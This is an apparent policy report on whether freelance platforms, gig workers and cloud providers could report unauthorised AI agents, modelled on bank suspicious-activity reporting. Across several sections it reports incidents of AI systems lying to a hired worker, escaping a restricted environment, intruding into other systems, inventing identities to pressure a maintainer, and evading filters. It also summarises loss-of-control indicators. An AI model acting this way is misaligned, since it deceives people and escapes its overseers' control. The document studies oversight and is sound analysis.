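| Trigger | Evidence a platform or worker would have | Innocent cases it would catch | Harmful cases it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The client is an AI | The channel the job came through, or the client's own statement | Every agent doing what its owner asked | Agents that use the ordinary website |
| The client hides that it is an AI | A false label, or a false answer to a question | Agents whose owners prefer not to mention it | Unauthorised agents that are open about being AI |
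| No accountable person can be named | A failed identity check, or a payment nobody can trace | People who value privacy or lack documents | Agents using their owner's account, and clients with bought identities |
| The task matches a list of dangerous or unlawful patterns | The wording of the listing | Property agents, researchers and security testers | Harmful projects split into harmless-looking jobs |

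In early 2026, a worker might reasonably have reported an AI client simply because AI clients were unusual. That is harder to justify once agents are ordinary customers, and a platform that advertises for them can hardly treat them as suspects. RentAHuman, for example, announces on its home page that "AI agents can now hire people in the real world" and suggests jobs such as inspecting a storefront, which is similar to photographing a loading bay.

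This trigger also fails to separate authorised agents from unauthorised ones, because both are AI clients. Reports would increase with honest use of agents, without helping investigators identify the unauthorised ones. In the RentAHuman sample, a platform would have had to report about a third of all listings. The rule would also penalise owners who let their agents use the channel meant for agents.

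A client that lies about being an AI gives better grounds for suspicion. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) describes a test of OpenAI's GPT-4 before its release, in which the model hired a TaskRabbit worker to solve a CAPTCHA. The worker noticed something odd and asked whether it was a robot. The model replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker, who had no way to check this, solved the puzzle. He could have accurately reported the lie, but a report that the agent was out of control would have been wrong, because OpenAI knew about the test.

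An agent's failure to say that it is an AI is weaker evidence. Luna, the agent that runs the shop in San Francisco, didn't say in its job adverts that it was an AI, but its owners had authorised the hiring. A platform could look for listings labelled "human" that arrived through a software channel, but on RentAHuman that label was apparently the default. An agent that has misunderstood its instructions also has no reason to hide anything, and the agent that wrote about "my human David" was open about being an AI.

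The third trigger has the closest parallel in banking. FFIEC's *Money Laundering and Terrorist Financing "Red Flags"* lists identity documents that a bank cannot readily verify, disconnected telephones, and shell companies reluctant to say who controls them. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) similarly argues that a firm that accepts an unregistered agent does not know who the customer is, whether the customer authorised the agent, or how far that authority goes.

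One recent incident would have met this test. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded a package to PyPI, a public library of Python software, during a hacking exercise. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), the model needed an email address to open a PyPI account, and a phone number to get the email address. After failing to get money for a number, it found a free email provider and registered. PyPI probably could not have named anyone behind that account. But the test would also have flagged the many human programmers who publish under a pseudonym with a free email address. Like any identity check, it would also miss an agent that uses its owner's account.

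A platform can apply the fourth trigger using only the listing, without knowing who the client is. If the list is limited to unlawful requests, the report concerns a possible offence, as in banking. The seven rules that Mehta and Deshkumar wrote for RentAHuman are a rough version of such a list. Their rule on contact or payment outside the site flagged 18 listings, many of which asked workers to make contact through WhatsApp, Telegram or Snapchat. All 18 counted as abusive, but on a site where clients often arrange jobs by WhatsApp, the same rule could flag thousands of honest ones. The trigger also misses jobs that are harmful only because of what they contribute to. As Mehta and Deshkumar point out, a request to confirm opening hours looks harmless however the answer will be used.

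### How many flags would be right?

The RentAHuman rules wrongly flagged one of the 252 innocent listings in the sample (about 0.4%), and 98% of their flags were correct.

That figure depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all tasks that are harmful before anyone screens them. In this sample it was 51 in 303, or about one in six. Unauthorised or seriously harmful tasks would presumably be much rarer on a large, well-run platform. Suppose one task in 10,000 is harmful, the rules miss none of them, and they still wrongly flag one innocent task in 252. The last two assumptions are generous, because the study never tested its rules on new listings.

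Among a million tasks, 100 would then be harmful and 999,900 innocent. The rules would flag all 100 harmful tasks and 999,900 ÷ 252 ≈ 3,968 innocent ones, so about 2.5% of the 4,068 flagged tasks would be harmful. The rules are as accurate as before, but there are now far more innocent tasks they could wrongly flag.

| Share of tasks that are harmful | Harmful tasks flagged, per million | Innocent tasks flagged, per million | Share of flags that are right |
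|---|---|---|---|
| 51 in 303 (RentAHuman sample) | 168,317 | 3,300 | 98% |
| 1 in 100 (assumed) | 10,000 | 3,929 | 72% |
| 1 in 1,000 (assumed) | 1,000 | 3,964 | 20% |
| 1 in 10,000 (assumed) | 100 | 3,968 | 2.5% |
| 1 in 23,501 (Anthropic's test runs) | 43 | 3,968 | 1.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 (assumed) | 10 | 3,968 | 0.25% |

The rate of 1 in 23,501 comes from Anthropic's review of 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, Anthropic found six runs in which Claude had reached the open internet and got into other organisations' systems. These were tests, not jobs for workers, so the rate gives only a rough idea of how rare such behaviour might be.

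More tasks mean more flags to review, but the percentages stay the same. If one task in 10,000 is harmful, a small site with 10,000 tasks a month would flag about 40 innocent clients for each harmful one. A platform with 100 million tasks a month would flag nearly 400,000 innocent clients.

The error rate matters just as much. With only one mistake in 252, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.01% to 2.2%. If one task in 10,000 is harmful, half of the flags would be right at the lower rate, but only about 0.5% at the higher one. If the 16 abusive listings that the study does not explain were innocent, the error rate would be 6.3%, and only one flag in 635 would be right.

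Screening can be useful even when the percentage is low, since a platform can check its flags before reporting anything. If a check takes 15 minutes and costs the $37.79 an hour that FinCEN assumes for bank staff, reviewing all 4,068 flags would cost about $38,000, or $380 for each harmful task. If each of the million jobs pays $25, that is 0.15% of their total value. This calculation assumes that the reviewer can recognise a harmful task, which is easy when the request is for 100 email accounts. For the photograph of the loading bay, the reviewer would have little more information than the software had, and would have to ask the account holder.

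The platform could also reduce false flags by reporting only tasks that match the list and have no accountable person behind them. Suppose it cannot name the person behind 5% of innocent clients, and these clients are no more likely than others to post listings that the rules flag. Innocent flags would then fall from 3,968 to about 198. If all 100 harmful tasks also came from clients it could not name, about a third of the flagged tasks would be harmful. But if it could name the person behind half of the harmful tasks, it would miss those 50, and only about a fifth of the flagged tasks would be harmful.

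### Where banks get their red flags

Banks have less trouble writing such lists because they can draw on thousands of past cases. For its March advisory on health care fraud, FinCEN (2026) used banks' reports, public sources and information from law enforcement. Financial firms filed more than 3,800 initial suspicious activity reports in this category in 2025 alone.

The advisory describes one prosecution at length. According to the indictment, a criminal group based in Russia and elsewhere bought dozens of medical equipment companies and paid stand-ins to pose as their owners. It then billed Medicare for $10.6 billion in false claims and moved money abroad through shell companies and digital assets. Many of the advisory's two dozen red flags match features of this case, such as a company whose insurance payments jump soon after a change of owner, or one that is paid for medical equipment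 but buys hardly any.

FinCEN warns that no single red flag is enough to show that activity is suspicious, and FFIEC gives a similar warning about its longer, general list. Banks are supposed to consider several flags together with the customer's history. FinCEN also keeps studying health care fraud as reports come in, and its *FTA Health Care Fraud* (2026) analyses 5,702 reports filed over 12 months.

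There is no comparable record for unauthorised agents. In August 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, reviewed the summer's main incidents, which came from OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. There were few incidents, and all involved computer systems, not hired workers. They also shared unusual conditions, with some safety filters off and nobody monitoring the agents in real time. A list of warning signs based on them might describe careless testing better than it describes agents at large.

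Regulators sometimes issue warnings before they have many cases. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international standards against money laundering, calls its *Artificial Intelligence and Deepfakes* a forward-looking study of "current and potential" risks. Business Standard reports that FATF warned AI agents could run millions of mule accounts for launderers. But a forecast cannot show how often honest customers behave in the same way, which largely determines the number of false positives.

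The lack of cases may be less of a problem for software that searches for unusual patterns, such as the systems Pavlidis and colleagues describe for spotting laundering methods that nobody has yet labelled. But these systems still need a picture of normal behaviour, and a new marketplace full of experiments and jokes doesn't offer much of one. An unusual task may also have the owner's permission, as the lobster did.

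### The seven warning indicators

The closest thing to a list of red flags for AI agents is in a February 2026 report from the Institute for Security and Technology. In it, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues propose seven indicators that humans may be losing control of an AI system. They borrowed their method from military intelligence, where analysts decide in advance what an enemy would do before an attack and then watch for it. The report uses "indicator" for a behaviour to watch for and "indication" for documented evidence that it has happened.

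| Indicator | Meaning | What an outside firm could see |
|---|---|---|
| Scheming | Secretly pursuing other goals while appearing to follow instructions | Very little, because the main signs are in the model's reasoning |
| Manipulation | Exploiting vulnerable people or weak oversight | Pressure on its own staff, users or workers |
| Deception | Systematically creating false beliefs | A lie that somebody manages to check |
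| Self-preservation | Avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement | Little, unless the system tries to move to the firm's computers |
| Unauthorised resource acquisition | Obtaining tools, access, data or human help beyond what is allowed | The request, but not whether the operator allowed it |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Competently pursuing a goal that training taught wrongly | A strange task, but not the intended goal |
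| Model and behaviour drift | Gradually becoming less safe during use | Almost nothing without records of earlier behaviour |

Unauthorised resource acquisition matters most here because Tkeshelashvili and colleagues count recruiting people through manipulation as part of it. They suggest detecting it through unexpected network connections, unusual requests for permissions and attempts to copy data out. The operator can look for all of these, but a freelance platform sees only a client who wants to hire someone.

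Even a clear breach can look ordinary from outside. The Institute for Security and Technology describes an OpenAI model that was told to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. The model spent about an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment, then submitted its work publicly on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. GitHub receives such submissions all the time, so this one need not have looked suspicious, and none of the four triggers would clearly have caught it.

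Outsiders noticed two of the summer's incidents. Hugging Face detected an intrusion into its systems, where OpenAI's agents took about 17,600 actions over four and a half days. In the UK institute's tests, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented online identities to pressure the maintainer, who recognised the attempt and refused the code. In both cases the agent's conduct was objectionable whoever was behind it, so nobody had to work out what its operator had permitted. This favours the fourth trigger, though a worker hired for a $25 errand will rarely see anything so blatant.

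The seven indicators were meant for governments and developers to judge the overall risk, on a scale from Level 0 (normal operation) to Level 5 (an emergency), not for reports on individual customers.

### A vague standard or a precise one

American banks work under a vague standard, "reason to suspect", and the red flags are only examples of what might meet it. Lawmakers could give platforms a similar duty, or they could require platforms to report only the tasks on a closed list, such as requests for accounts in bulk or for other people's login codes.

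Structuring, the practice of splitting cash transactions to stay under a reporting threshold, shows that a vague standard is harder to plan around than a precise one. An AI agent could exploit a published list of warning signs faster than a person could, by rewording a task until nothing on the list applied.

However, a platform has to turn even a vague standard into filters and instructions for its staff. A client can discover these by posting trial listings and seeing which ones are removed, and software can run these trials with almost no effort. Vagueness is also hard on innocent people. Pavlidis and colleagues note that when software infers suspicion from patterns, there may be no stable definition of what counts as suspicious, and secrecy rules limit what the people affected can learn. This makes it hard for them to dispute the judgment.

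Deliberate evasion may also be less of a problem with agents than with launderers. The Institute for Security and Technology concludes that the agents in the summer's incidents were focused on their tasks and had no broader goal. Such an agent would have no special reason to study the reporting rules. But it might study them if a rejected listing blocked its task, much as the agent in the UK tests invented people when it needed a maintainer's approval.

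The main argument for a precise standard is that it produces fewer defensive reports. A platform that knows exactly what it must report can report only that. Under a vague duty backed by fines, it would be tempted to report its doubtful cases too, and by the calculation above it could have nearly 4,000 flags on innocent tasks for every 100 harmful tasks.

A precise rule can produce an even larger number of useless reports than a vague one if lawmakers draw it too widely. American firms file about 21.5 million cash reports a year under a rule that requires almost no judgment. A vaguer standard also doesn't always lead to more filing, since the Dutch and Italian reforms had opposite results.

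Detailed wording does not remove the need for judgment either. On Tkeshelashvili and colleagues' scale, two or more indicators in the same system can be enough for Level 3. The institute counted three in the agent in the UK tests, yet placed the summer's incidents at Level 2. It may have thought that incidents during tests deserved a lower rating, but another reader could apply the same scale and choose a different level.

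For now, a short, precise list seems the better choice for a compulsory duty. Platforms have too few past cases to learn what "reason to suspect" should mean for an unauthorised agent, so each would have to define it for itself. A list of requests that are unlawful whoever sends them could be based on frauds that platforms already know. Platforms could report other cases, such as the photograph of the loading bay, voluntarily if lawmakers gave them the same safe harbour that protects American banks when they do so.

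## Could freelance platforms and workers do the reporting?

Freelance platforms could report some AI-directed tasks, because they can compare everything a client posts. Workers are better placed to notice a strange request, but they can't investigate it and usually lose money by refusing the job. The most workable arrangement is probably for workers to tell the platform about strange requests and for the platform to decide whether to file a report, just as a bank decides after a cashier tells an analyst about an odd customer.

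### What each of them can see

| Subject | Platform | Worker |
|---|---|---|
| The client | Name, payment method, logins, and the channel each job came through | A display name, a label and perhaps some reviews |
| The work | Every listing and message on the site | One listing and the client's messages about it |
| The place | An address at most | The building, the people there and anything out of the ordinary |
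| What they could report | Linked jobs, mismatched names, a sudden change in an account's activity | An odd request, a lie, or instructions that change halfway through |

The photographer at the loading bay might notice that the client, having received the pictures, is now asking when the guards change shift, and the platform might notice that the same account has hired four other people to photograph the building from other sides. But neither can see what the account's owner allowed an agent to do.

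Large platforms already check a lot of job posts. Upwork (2026) describes its screening in a transparency report for 2025, when clients posted more than two million jobs. Language models compare every new post with the company's rules, and that year they caught nearly 40,000 bad listings that other software and users had missed. Upwork also blocked about 553,600 potential scam jobs before they were posted. If it had to report each of those to the government, it would file more than a tenth as many reports as all American financial firms combined.

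Upwork's users sent in 240,800 reports, and the company acted on 79,976 of them, about a third. That looks far better than any yield in banking, but the action could be as mild as a warning, and the rules cover much more than crime. The speed may matter more, since the median review took 22 minutes, which would often be quick enough to stop a photographer who had not yet left home.

Payment firms see some of this activity too. According to a July 2026 JURIST commentary, RentAHuman settles its payments through ordinary cards and bank transfers, so firms that already file suspicious activity reports handle the money. These firms can see a $25 charge but can't see the request that led to it.

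### What people have proposed

Nobody appears to have published a detailed proposal to make freelance platforms or workers report AI clients. *How Proactive Digital Detection Is the New Frontline Against Financial Crime* (Kitzes, 2025) comes closest to proposing such a duty for platforms. Kitzes, a law student writing for an association of financial-crime specialists, wants technology companies to verify their users, look harder at risky ones and file "AI-SARs" about suspicious behaviour online. Kitzes argues that banks notice too late, because by the time a suspicious payment appears, a trafficker or scammer has already won the victim's trust.

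This applies well to the loading bay example, where the platform sees the request before anyone takes a picture. But Kitzes is concerned with grooming, child abuse images and fraud, which are harmful whoever is behind them. Kitzes also doesn't say who would receive the reports or how companies would avoid sending too many.

To make suspicious jobs easier to recognise, Mehta and Deshkumar want RentAHuman to show workers whether a listing came through the website or a software channel, and to limit how fast one account can post. They also propose a payment lock, so that a client could not cancel payment after people had applied and take their work for free. A similar lock could protect a worker who reports a job halfway through.

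Their most useful idea for dealing with unauthorised agents is a check in the software that connects an agent to the marketplace. The agent could not post a job in a risky category until a human approved it. If that human is the agent's owner, the job would be reviewed by the one person who knows what the agent is supposed to be doing. However, an agent could avoid the check by using the ordinary website.

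Krook comes closest to describing a duty on workers. He thinks courts may come to expect workers to take reasonable care that an AI agent's orders are not illegal or mistaken. A worker who accepted a huge transfer of money for an agent without asking questions would then be negligent. But a worker could meet this duty to check by turning the job down, without reporting it to anyone. The duty also depends on workers knowing when they are dealing with an agent, and on RentAHuman they usually don't.

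The JURIST commentary asks who the other party to the contract is, whether the worker is an employee, and who is responsible for a crime. It does not propose reporting, but it points out that payment goes out automatically when a task is marked complete, without anyone at the platform seeing how the tasks fit together. A reporting duty would change this only if it required platforms to compare a client's jobs.

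### The warnings about North Korean IT workers

Governments have already asked freelance platforms to look for one kind of hidden user: North Korean programmers working under false names. Thousands of them take remote jobs and send most of their pay to the North Korean state, which spends it partly on weapons. The first detailed U.S. warning, *Guidance on the Democratic People's Republic of Korea Information Technology Workers* (State Department, Treasury and FBI, 2022), explains that some forge identity documents, while others buy or rent the accounts of real freelancers.

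The guidance gives freelance and payment platforms nine red flags. They include:

- several accounts that log in from one internet address
- one account that logs in from several countries within a short time
- an account that stays logged in for days
- identical bidding documents across different accounts
- a fake client account that exists to give a developer good ratings

It also suggests that platforms interview new users by video, call the clients named on invoices at numbers they find independently, and block all activity on a new account until they have fully verified it.

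None of this made reporting compulsory. The guidance says the FBI "encourages" companies to report suspicious activity, and it mentions a legal duty to report only for financial institutions. The U.S. and South Korean governments (2023) added more warning signs the next year, but in 2024 the FBI still only recommended that businesses report. Eleven governments, including the U.S., then issued the *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026), which urges platforms to check identities more strictly and detect suspicious accounts but does not require them to report what they find.

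The pressure on companies to report comes from sanctions law. According to Fisher Phillips' *North Korean Scammers Are Posing as IT Freelancers*, the US Treasury can impose civil penalties on a company that unknowingly pays a sanctioned person, and may be more lenient if the company reported the matter and cooperated. A company that discovers such a payment therefore has a reason to report it, although doing so reveals its own violation. Platforms would have no such reason to report an unauthorised agent, because dealing with one breaks no law.

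The results are hard to judge because no government appears to have published how many reports the platforms made or what came of them. The Treasury estimated that the scheme earned nearly $800 million in 2024, according to Baker McKenzie's *Multiple Governments Issue Joint Alert on North Korean IT Workers*. Holland & Knight (2026) still put the figure at $800 million a year in August 2026. Fortune (2025) reported that prosecutors had indicted dozens of people in two years, but that cybersecurity experts saw no deterrent effect.

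NK News' *North Korean IT workers sell their skills on freelance platform Upwork* describes a UN report that found North Koreans using Upwork throughout 2021 and 2022. The company says proposals from "bad-actor" freelancers fell by 82% in 2025, but doesn't say how many of those freelancers were North Korean.

Four of the nine signs that the 2026 alert lists for platforms are nearly the same as in 2022: shared internet addresses, rapid changes of internet address, very long login sessions and fake reviews. North Korean workers apparently still behave in ways that platforms could have been looking for since 2022. No public evidence shows that the warnings shrank the scheme, though it might have grown faster without them.

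The workers also adapted. Heiner's *From North Korean IT Workers to IT Recruiters* describes a shift towards recruiting people outside North Korea and taking over their identities and platform accounts. Some of these recruits don't know whom they are helping. UN experts cited in the 2022 guidance found that North Koreans also sought out platforms with weaker checks. An unauthorised agent could do both, and may already have its owner's verified account.

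Some firms have reported voluntarily. OpenAI's *Deceptive Employment Scheme* (2025) describes how the company banned dozens of accounts that used its models to write fake CVs and invent excuses for avoiding video calls. OpenAI shared what it learned with other companies and the authorities, though it could not confirm that the users were North Korean. It gave up little by banning so few accounts, but a marketplace that depends on AI clients would find it harder to act against them.

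The red flags themselves would work poorly for AI clients. An AI agent doing just what its owner wants may stay logged in for days, share a rented server with other agents and reuse the same template for every job. A platform that applied the 2022 list would flag many such agents.

One part of the North Korean scheme is much closer to AI-directed work. Some North Korean managers hired teams of foreign freelancers to buy software and deal with customers. These freelancers usually didn't know who employed them, which put them in the same position as the photographer. Yet the 2022 guidance and the 2026 alert list warning signs only for platforms and hiring companies, not for freelancers with a strange client.

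### Reasons to stay silent

A worker who reports a client gives up the fee and any future work from that client. The worker may also fear blame. Under Taskrabbit's *Community Standards Policy*, people can lose their accounts for taking part in a prohibited task, so a worker who reports a job halfway through risks losing their account by admitting they started it. The report is also evidence that the worker was suspicious, which matters if criminal liability depends on knowledge. Krook adds that when the client is untraceable, the worker may be the only person the police can identify, and the police may be keen to hold somebody responsible.

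Staying silent also carries some legal risk, because a court may treat workers who deliberately avoid asking questions as if they knew about the crime. But a worker considering a $25 errand is unlikely to know this, and the easiest response to a suspicious job is to skip it. Skipping it protects the worker but leaves the listing up for someone else to accept.

Platforms would lose money by reporting. If a platform keeps 10% of each payment, it earns $2.50 on a $25 job, so one report at FinCEN's estimated cost of $75 would use up the fees from 30 jobs. The platform may also lose the client to a competitor that asks fewer questions.

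Heavy fines would give platforms a reason to report, but they would probably report too much and too carelessly. Upwork's appeals show that a large platform can often be wrong about its users. In 2025 it received 110,487 appeals against suspensions and granted 32,980, or about 30%. People with a good case are more likely to appeal, so this is not the error rate for all suspensions. But a client whom a platform had secretly reported to the government could not appeal.

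A platform could also avoid the problem by banning AI agents. Some agents would then pose as people on the ordinary website, and the platform would lose its best evidence of which jobs came from software. RentAHuman received about a third of its early listings through software channels, so a ban would also lose it much of its business.

Cautious platforms can shut out workers as well as clients. The lawyer in Iran who wrote the JURIST commentary tried to register on RentAHuman and learned that its jobs were not available in his country, with no law cited. Stricter identity checks would also require honest freelancers to hand over more documents and video of themselves.

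### Which remedies would help

The easiest remedy is a button for reporting suspicious jobs. The *Acceptable Use Policy* of Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, directs workers to a link marked "Report this HIT" (a HIT is a task). Mechanical Turk closed to new customers in July 2026, but other sites can easily copy the idea, and Upwork already has something similar. Pressing a button takes seconds, compared with almost two hours for a bank's report, and the worker doesn't have to decide whether the client is an AI. A reviewer at the platform can then look at the client's other jobs and ask the account holder about them.

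Workers would probably use the button more if they heard back. Upwork now emails people who report something to tell them whether it found a violation, whereas banks rarely learn whether their reports were useful. A platform could send such emails without revealing whether it had also told the government.

A safe harbour would remove some of the fear, and workers need one more than banks do because they have no lawyers or compliance staff. It could work like the British defence to a money laundering charge, but without the waiting period. A worker who stopped and reported the job before finishing it would not be liable for the work already done. Protection for people who report afterwards would need limits, or an accomplice could use a late report to escape punishment. But a safe harbour alone would probably not produce many reports from platforms. Banks have had both legal protection and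 the threat of penalties, so their record doesn't show that protection alone is enough.

Rewards look less promising. The US State Department offers up to $5 million for information on North Korea's illicit activity online, which may tempt an insider who knows a lot, but a gig worker knows about only one job. Suppose only 2.5% of workers' reports were right, the same share as for software flags when one task in 10,000 is harmful. A reward for confirmed cases would then have to be $1,000 to offset, on average, the loss of a $25 job. Paying a few dollars for every report would be worse, since people who will follow an Instagram account for $1 would presumably also report strangers for $5. Takáts's model implies charging for weak reports instead of paying for them.

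It would be simpler to pay workers for the job they gave up, once a reviewer agreed their doubts were reasonable. RentAHuman says it holds the client's payment in escrow until the work is done, so the money would often already be there. The platform would have to watch for people who accepted jobs only to report them.

Lawmakers could also exempt small platforms. Banking offers some support for this, because a few large firms file many of the reports and compliance is harder for small banks. But RentAHuman was new and had few listings when Mehta and Deshkumar studied it, so a size exemption would probably have covered the site with the most traceable AI clients. The North Korean workers also preferred platforms with light checks, which is another reason to doubt such an exemption. A better rule might cover platforms of any size that offer a channel for AI agents, and other platforms only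 once they are large.

The duty would need some enforcement on the platforms it covered, since nearly all Australian wealth management firms filed no reports under theirs. The Italian evidence favours inspections with modest consequences, which brought in more reports with no clear loss of quality. An inspector could similarly visit a freelance platform, press the report button on a few test listings and check how the platform responded.

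## Could cloud providers do the reporting?

Cloud providers, which rent out computers over the internet, resemble banks more closely than freelance platforms do. They bill for every hour of use, and the largest have staff who check customers against sanctions lists. But they usually can't see what a customer's software is doing, and most of the proposed rules target large AI projects or Chinese companies. Almost none of those rules would cover an unauthorised agent renting a single server.

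### What an agent would rent, and what the provider sees

An AI agent's operator typically pays an AI company for access to a model and runs the rest of the agent's software on an ordinary computer or a rented server. The operator can stop the agent by closing the account. To keep running after that, the agent would need computers that the operator doesn't control. Egan and Heim compare this to a computer worm that looks for more computing power to copy itself. An agent could run on those computers only if it had the files that make up a model. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the files of their best models to themselves, but anyone can download the files of an open-weight model, because its developer has published them.

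An agent might also need something much smaller. If its owner asked it to tidy up some data and the owner's laptop was too slow, it might rent a server for the weekend with the owner's card. Like hiring the photographer, this would be a cheap, unapproved purchase on a real account.

How much a provider could report depends on what it sells.

| | Firm that rents out servers | Firm that sells access to an AI model |
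|---|---|---|
| Customer | Account name, payment method, logins | The same |
| Use | Number and type of chips, hours, how the chips are connected | Number of requests and the amount of text in each |
| Content | Usually none | Instructions and answers, unless the customer has arranged for the firm not to store them |

Cloud providers promise their customers confidentiality. According to Egan and Heim, some also sell "confidential" computing, which makes it technically impossible for them to look at a customer's data. Providers can ask what the servers are for but have few ways to check the answer. They may still notice a mismatch, for example if a customer who rented chips to run a finished model seems to be training a new one.

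Firms that sell access to models see far more, but they may not keep it for long. Ansari reports that OpenAI stores its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default and that Google's standard period is 90 days. OpenAI also lets approved customers opt out of storage. An American bank can take over a month to file a report and must keep the supporting documents for five years. If AI companies reported on a similar timetable, they could delete the evidence before an investigator asked for it, so any law requiring them to report would also need to require them to preserve logs.

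### Egan and Heim's scheme

Microsoft had already called for know-your-customer checks in AI when Egan and Heim published a detailed proposal in 2023 for how such a scheme might work.

The scheme starts with a threshold for the total number of calculations a customer's project uses. A provider can work out this total from its billing records without looking at the customer's data. Egan and Heim suggest an initial threshold of about the amount used to train GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. The provider would set warnings at, say, 50% and 80% of the threshold and cut off a customer who reached it without passing the identity checks.

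Those checks would require the customer to supply proof of incorporation, lists of directors and senior managers, the identities of the people who ultimately own the company, and a general description of what it would use the computing power for. The provider would keep records of the customers it served or refused, and report those who matched a "high-risk" profile set by the government. That profile might include a place on a US sanctions list, strong links to a country of concern, unclear sources of funding, or a request for much more computing power than leading models need.

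To file a suspicious activity report, a bank has to judge whether a transaction makes sense for that customer, whereas the cloud provider Egan and Heim describe would mostly compare the customer with a list. The provider's duty is easier to follow, but nearly everything on the list concerns who the customer is. An agent using the account of a respectable owner would match none of it.

Egan and Heim also looked at how banks came to comply with the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting rules. Regulators did not enforce the rules between 1972 and 1985, and few banks obeyed them. Reporting rose sharply only after a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985. Egan and Heim conclude that regulators of cloud providers should be willing to impose real penalties from the start, though the later history of defensive filing suggests that penalties can also go too far.

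Egan and Heim explicitly leave aside computing power used to run finished models, because the scheme was meant for tracking who trains powerful ones. They expect most customers to be either far above the threshold or far below it. That makes the threshold easy to apply to AI developers but almost useless for finding agents. GPT-4 cost an estimated $50 million to train. If reaching the threshold cost that much, an agent spending $1,000 a day on servers would take about 137 years to get there.

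A threshold low enough to catch such an agent would also cover universities, small companies and hobbyists. Egan and Heim reject a threshold that covers all AI models because it would collect "too much information to be useful". They mention a two-tier alternative, with light identity checks for all cloud customers and full checks for the few who train very large models. The light tier is the one that could affect an unauthorised agent, and the US government had already begun work on it.

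### What happened to the American rule

In January 2021 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to write rules requiring American cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI added a duty to report some foreign AI projects. The Department of Commerce (2024) proposed a rule covering both requirements on 29 January 2024.

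According to Cozen O'Connor's *U.S. Department of Commerce Proposes a New KYC Rule* (2024), the proposed identity checks covered even free trials, so they would have reached somebody renting a single small server. The National Law Review compares the checks to those done by banks. Although the rule was aimed at foreigners, a provider would presumably have had to ask every new customer for some information to find out who was foreign.

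The reporting duty was much narrower. Providers would have had to report foreign customers who they knew were training large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. They would not have had to report an agent that rented a server to run a program, even if they had realised that no human was involved.

Industry disliked the proposal. The i2Coalition (2024), which represents internet infrastructure companies, said that the definition of a cloud product lacked "a coherent and rational scope" and that providers could not tell what an adequate identity programme would require. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, argued in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) that the measures would be ineffective, create new privacy risks and put American providers at a disadvantage abroad. The uncertainty about identity programmes is especially important because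 firms that don't know what will satisfy a regulator tend to do too much.

The department stopped taking comments on 29 April 2024, and no final rule seems to have followed. Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* still lists the proposal as "processing consultation", and AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* lists it as proposed but not finalised. The government has since revoked Biden's order, which was the basis for the reports on AI training. The 2021 order on identity checks depends on a national emergency over foreign cyberattacks, which the president extended in March 2026 (Federal Register, *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities*, 2026). The department could therefore still finish the identity-check half of the rule, which matters more for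 agents.

Washington has meanwhile turned to a different problem, Chinese companies renting chips they cannot legally import. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls at the Commerce Department, took the view in 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS clear authority over such rentals. The House passed it 369 to 22 in January, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) reported that it was still moving through Congress at the end of July. IAPS's policy brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* argues that the Senate's version defines cloud services too narrowly.

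Without waiting for the bill, BIS issued a rule in November that it says should prevent companies from getting round existing restrictions "through remote computing arrangements involving data centers in third countries" (BIS, 2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule requires anyone exporting or transferring advanced chips to get a licence if they know that the chips will go into a data centre that provides a large amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo.

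"Large" means more than 12 million units on BIS's scale of processing performance. Chips such as Nvidia's H200 rate below 21,000 units each, according to the Federal Register (2026), so it would take at least 570 of them, typically installed eight to a server, to exceed the threshold.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Would it cover an agent renting one server? |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks on foreign cloud customers | Proposed in 2024, apparently never finalised | Yes, if the account holder was foreign |
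| Reports on foreign customers training large models | Proposed in 2024; the order behind it is revoked | No |
| Remote Access Security Act | Passed by the House; still in Congress in late July | Only if BIS used its new powers to regulate small rentals |
| BIS rule on chips in data centres | In force since 19 November | No |

The November rule will push data centres to find out who owns their larger customers, which is a kind of know-your-customer check. But it is a licensing rule, and a provider can comply fully without asking whether a customer's behaviour looks suspicious.

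### Twenty ways to govern a running model

Ansari's study, published in September 2026, examines what authorities could do about AI systems while they are in use, a question that Egan and Heim left open. It rates twenty mechanisms, including measuring how much text each customer processes, tracing requests to an account, limiting how fast a customer can send requests, and suspending access.

Fifteen of the twenty mechanisms are "currently deployable", meaning at least one major provider already uses the underlying technology commercially. A reporting duty would rely on several of these, so the government would not have to wait for new technology. But a deployable mechanism would not necessarily work as regulation. For instance, tracing a request to an account counts as deployable, even though Ansari says it falls short of the full identity checks banks perform.

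Ansari then assesses how well each mechanism would work against different opponents. The numbers below show how many of the twenty mechanisms are adequate against a customer who misuses a provider's model, and against an operator who runs the model and serves it to others.

| Opponent's resources | Customer | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 13 | 9 |
| Medium | 6 | 2 |
| High, such as a state | 3 | 0 |

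The zero is the study's most striking result, but we can infer little from it about unauthorised agents. A state can run models in its own data centres, where commercial providers have nothing to report. An unauthorised agent is more like the customer in the table if it calls a model through its owner's account, and more like the operator if it runs its own copy on rented servers.

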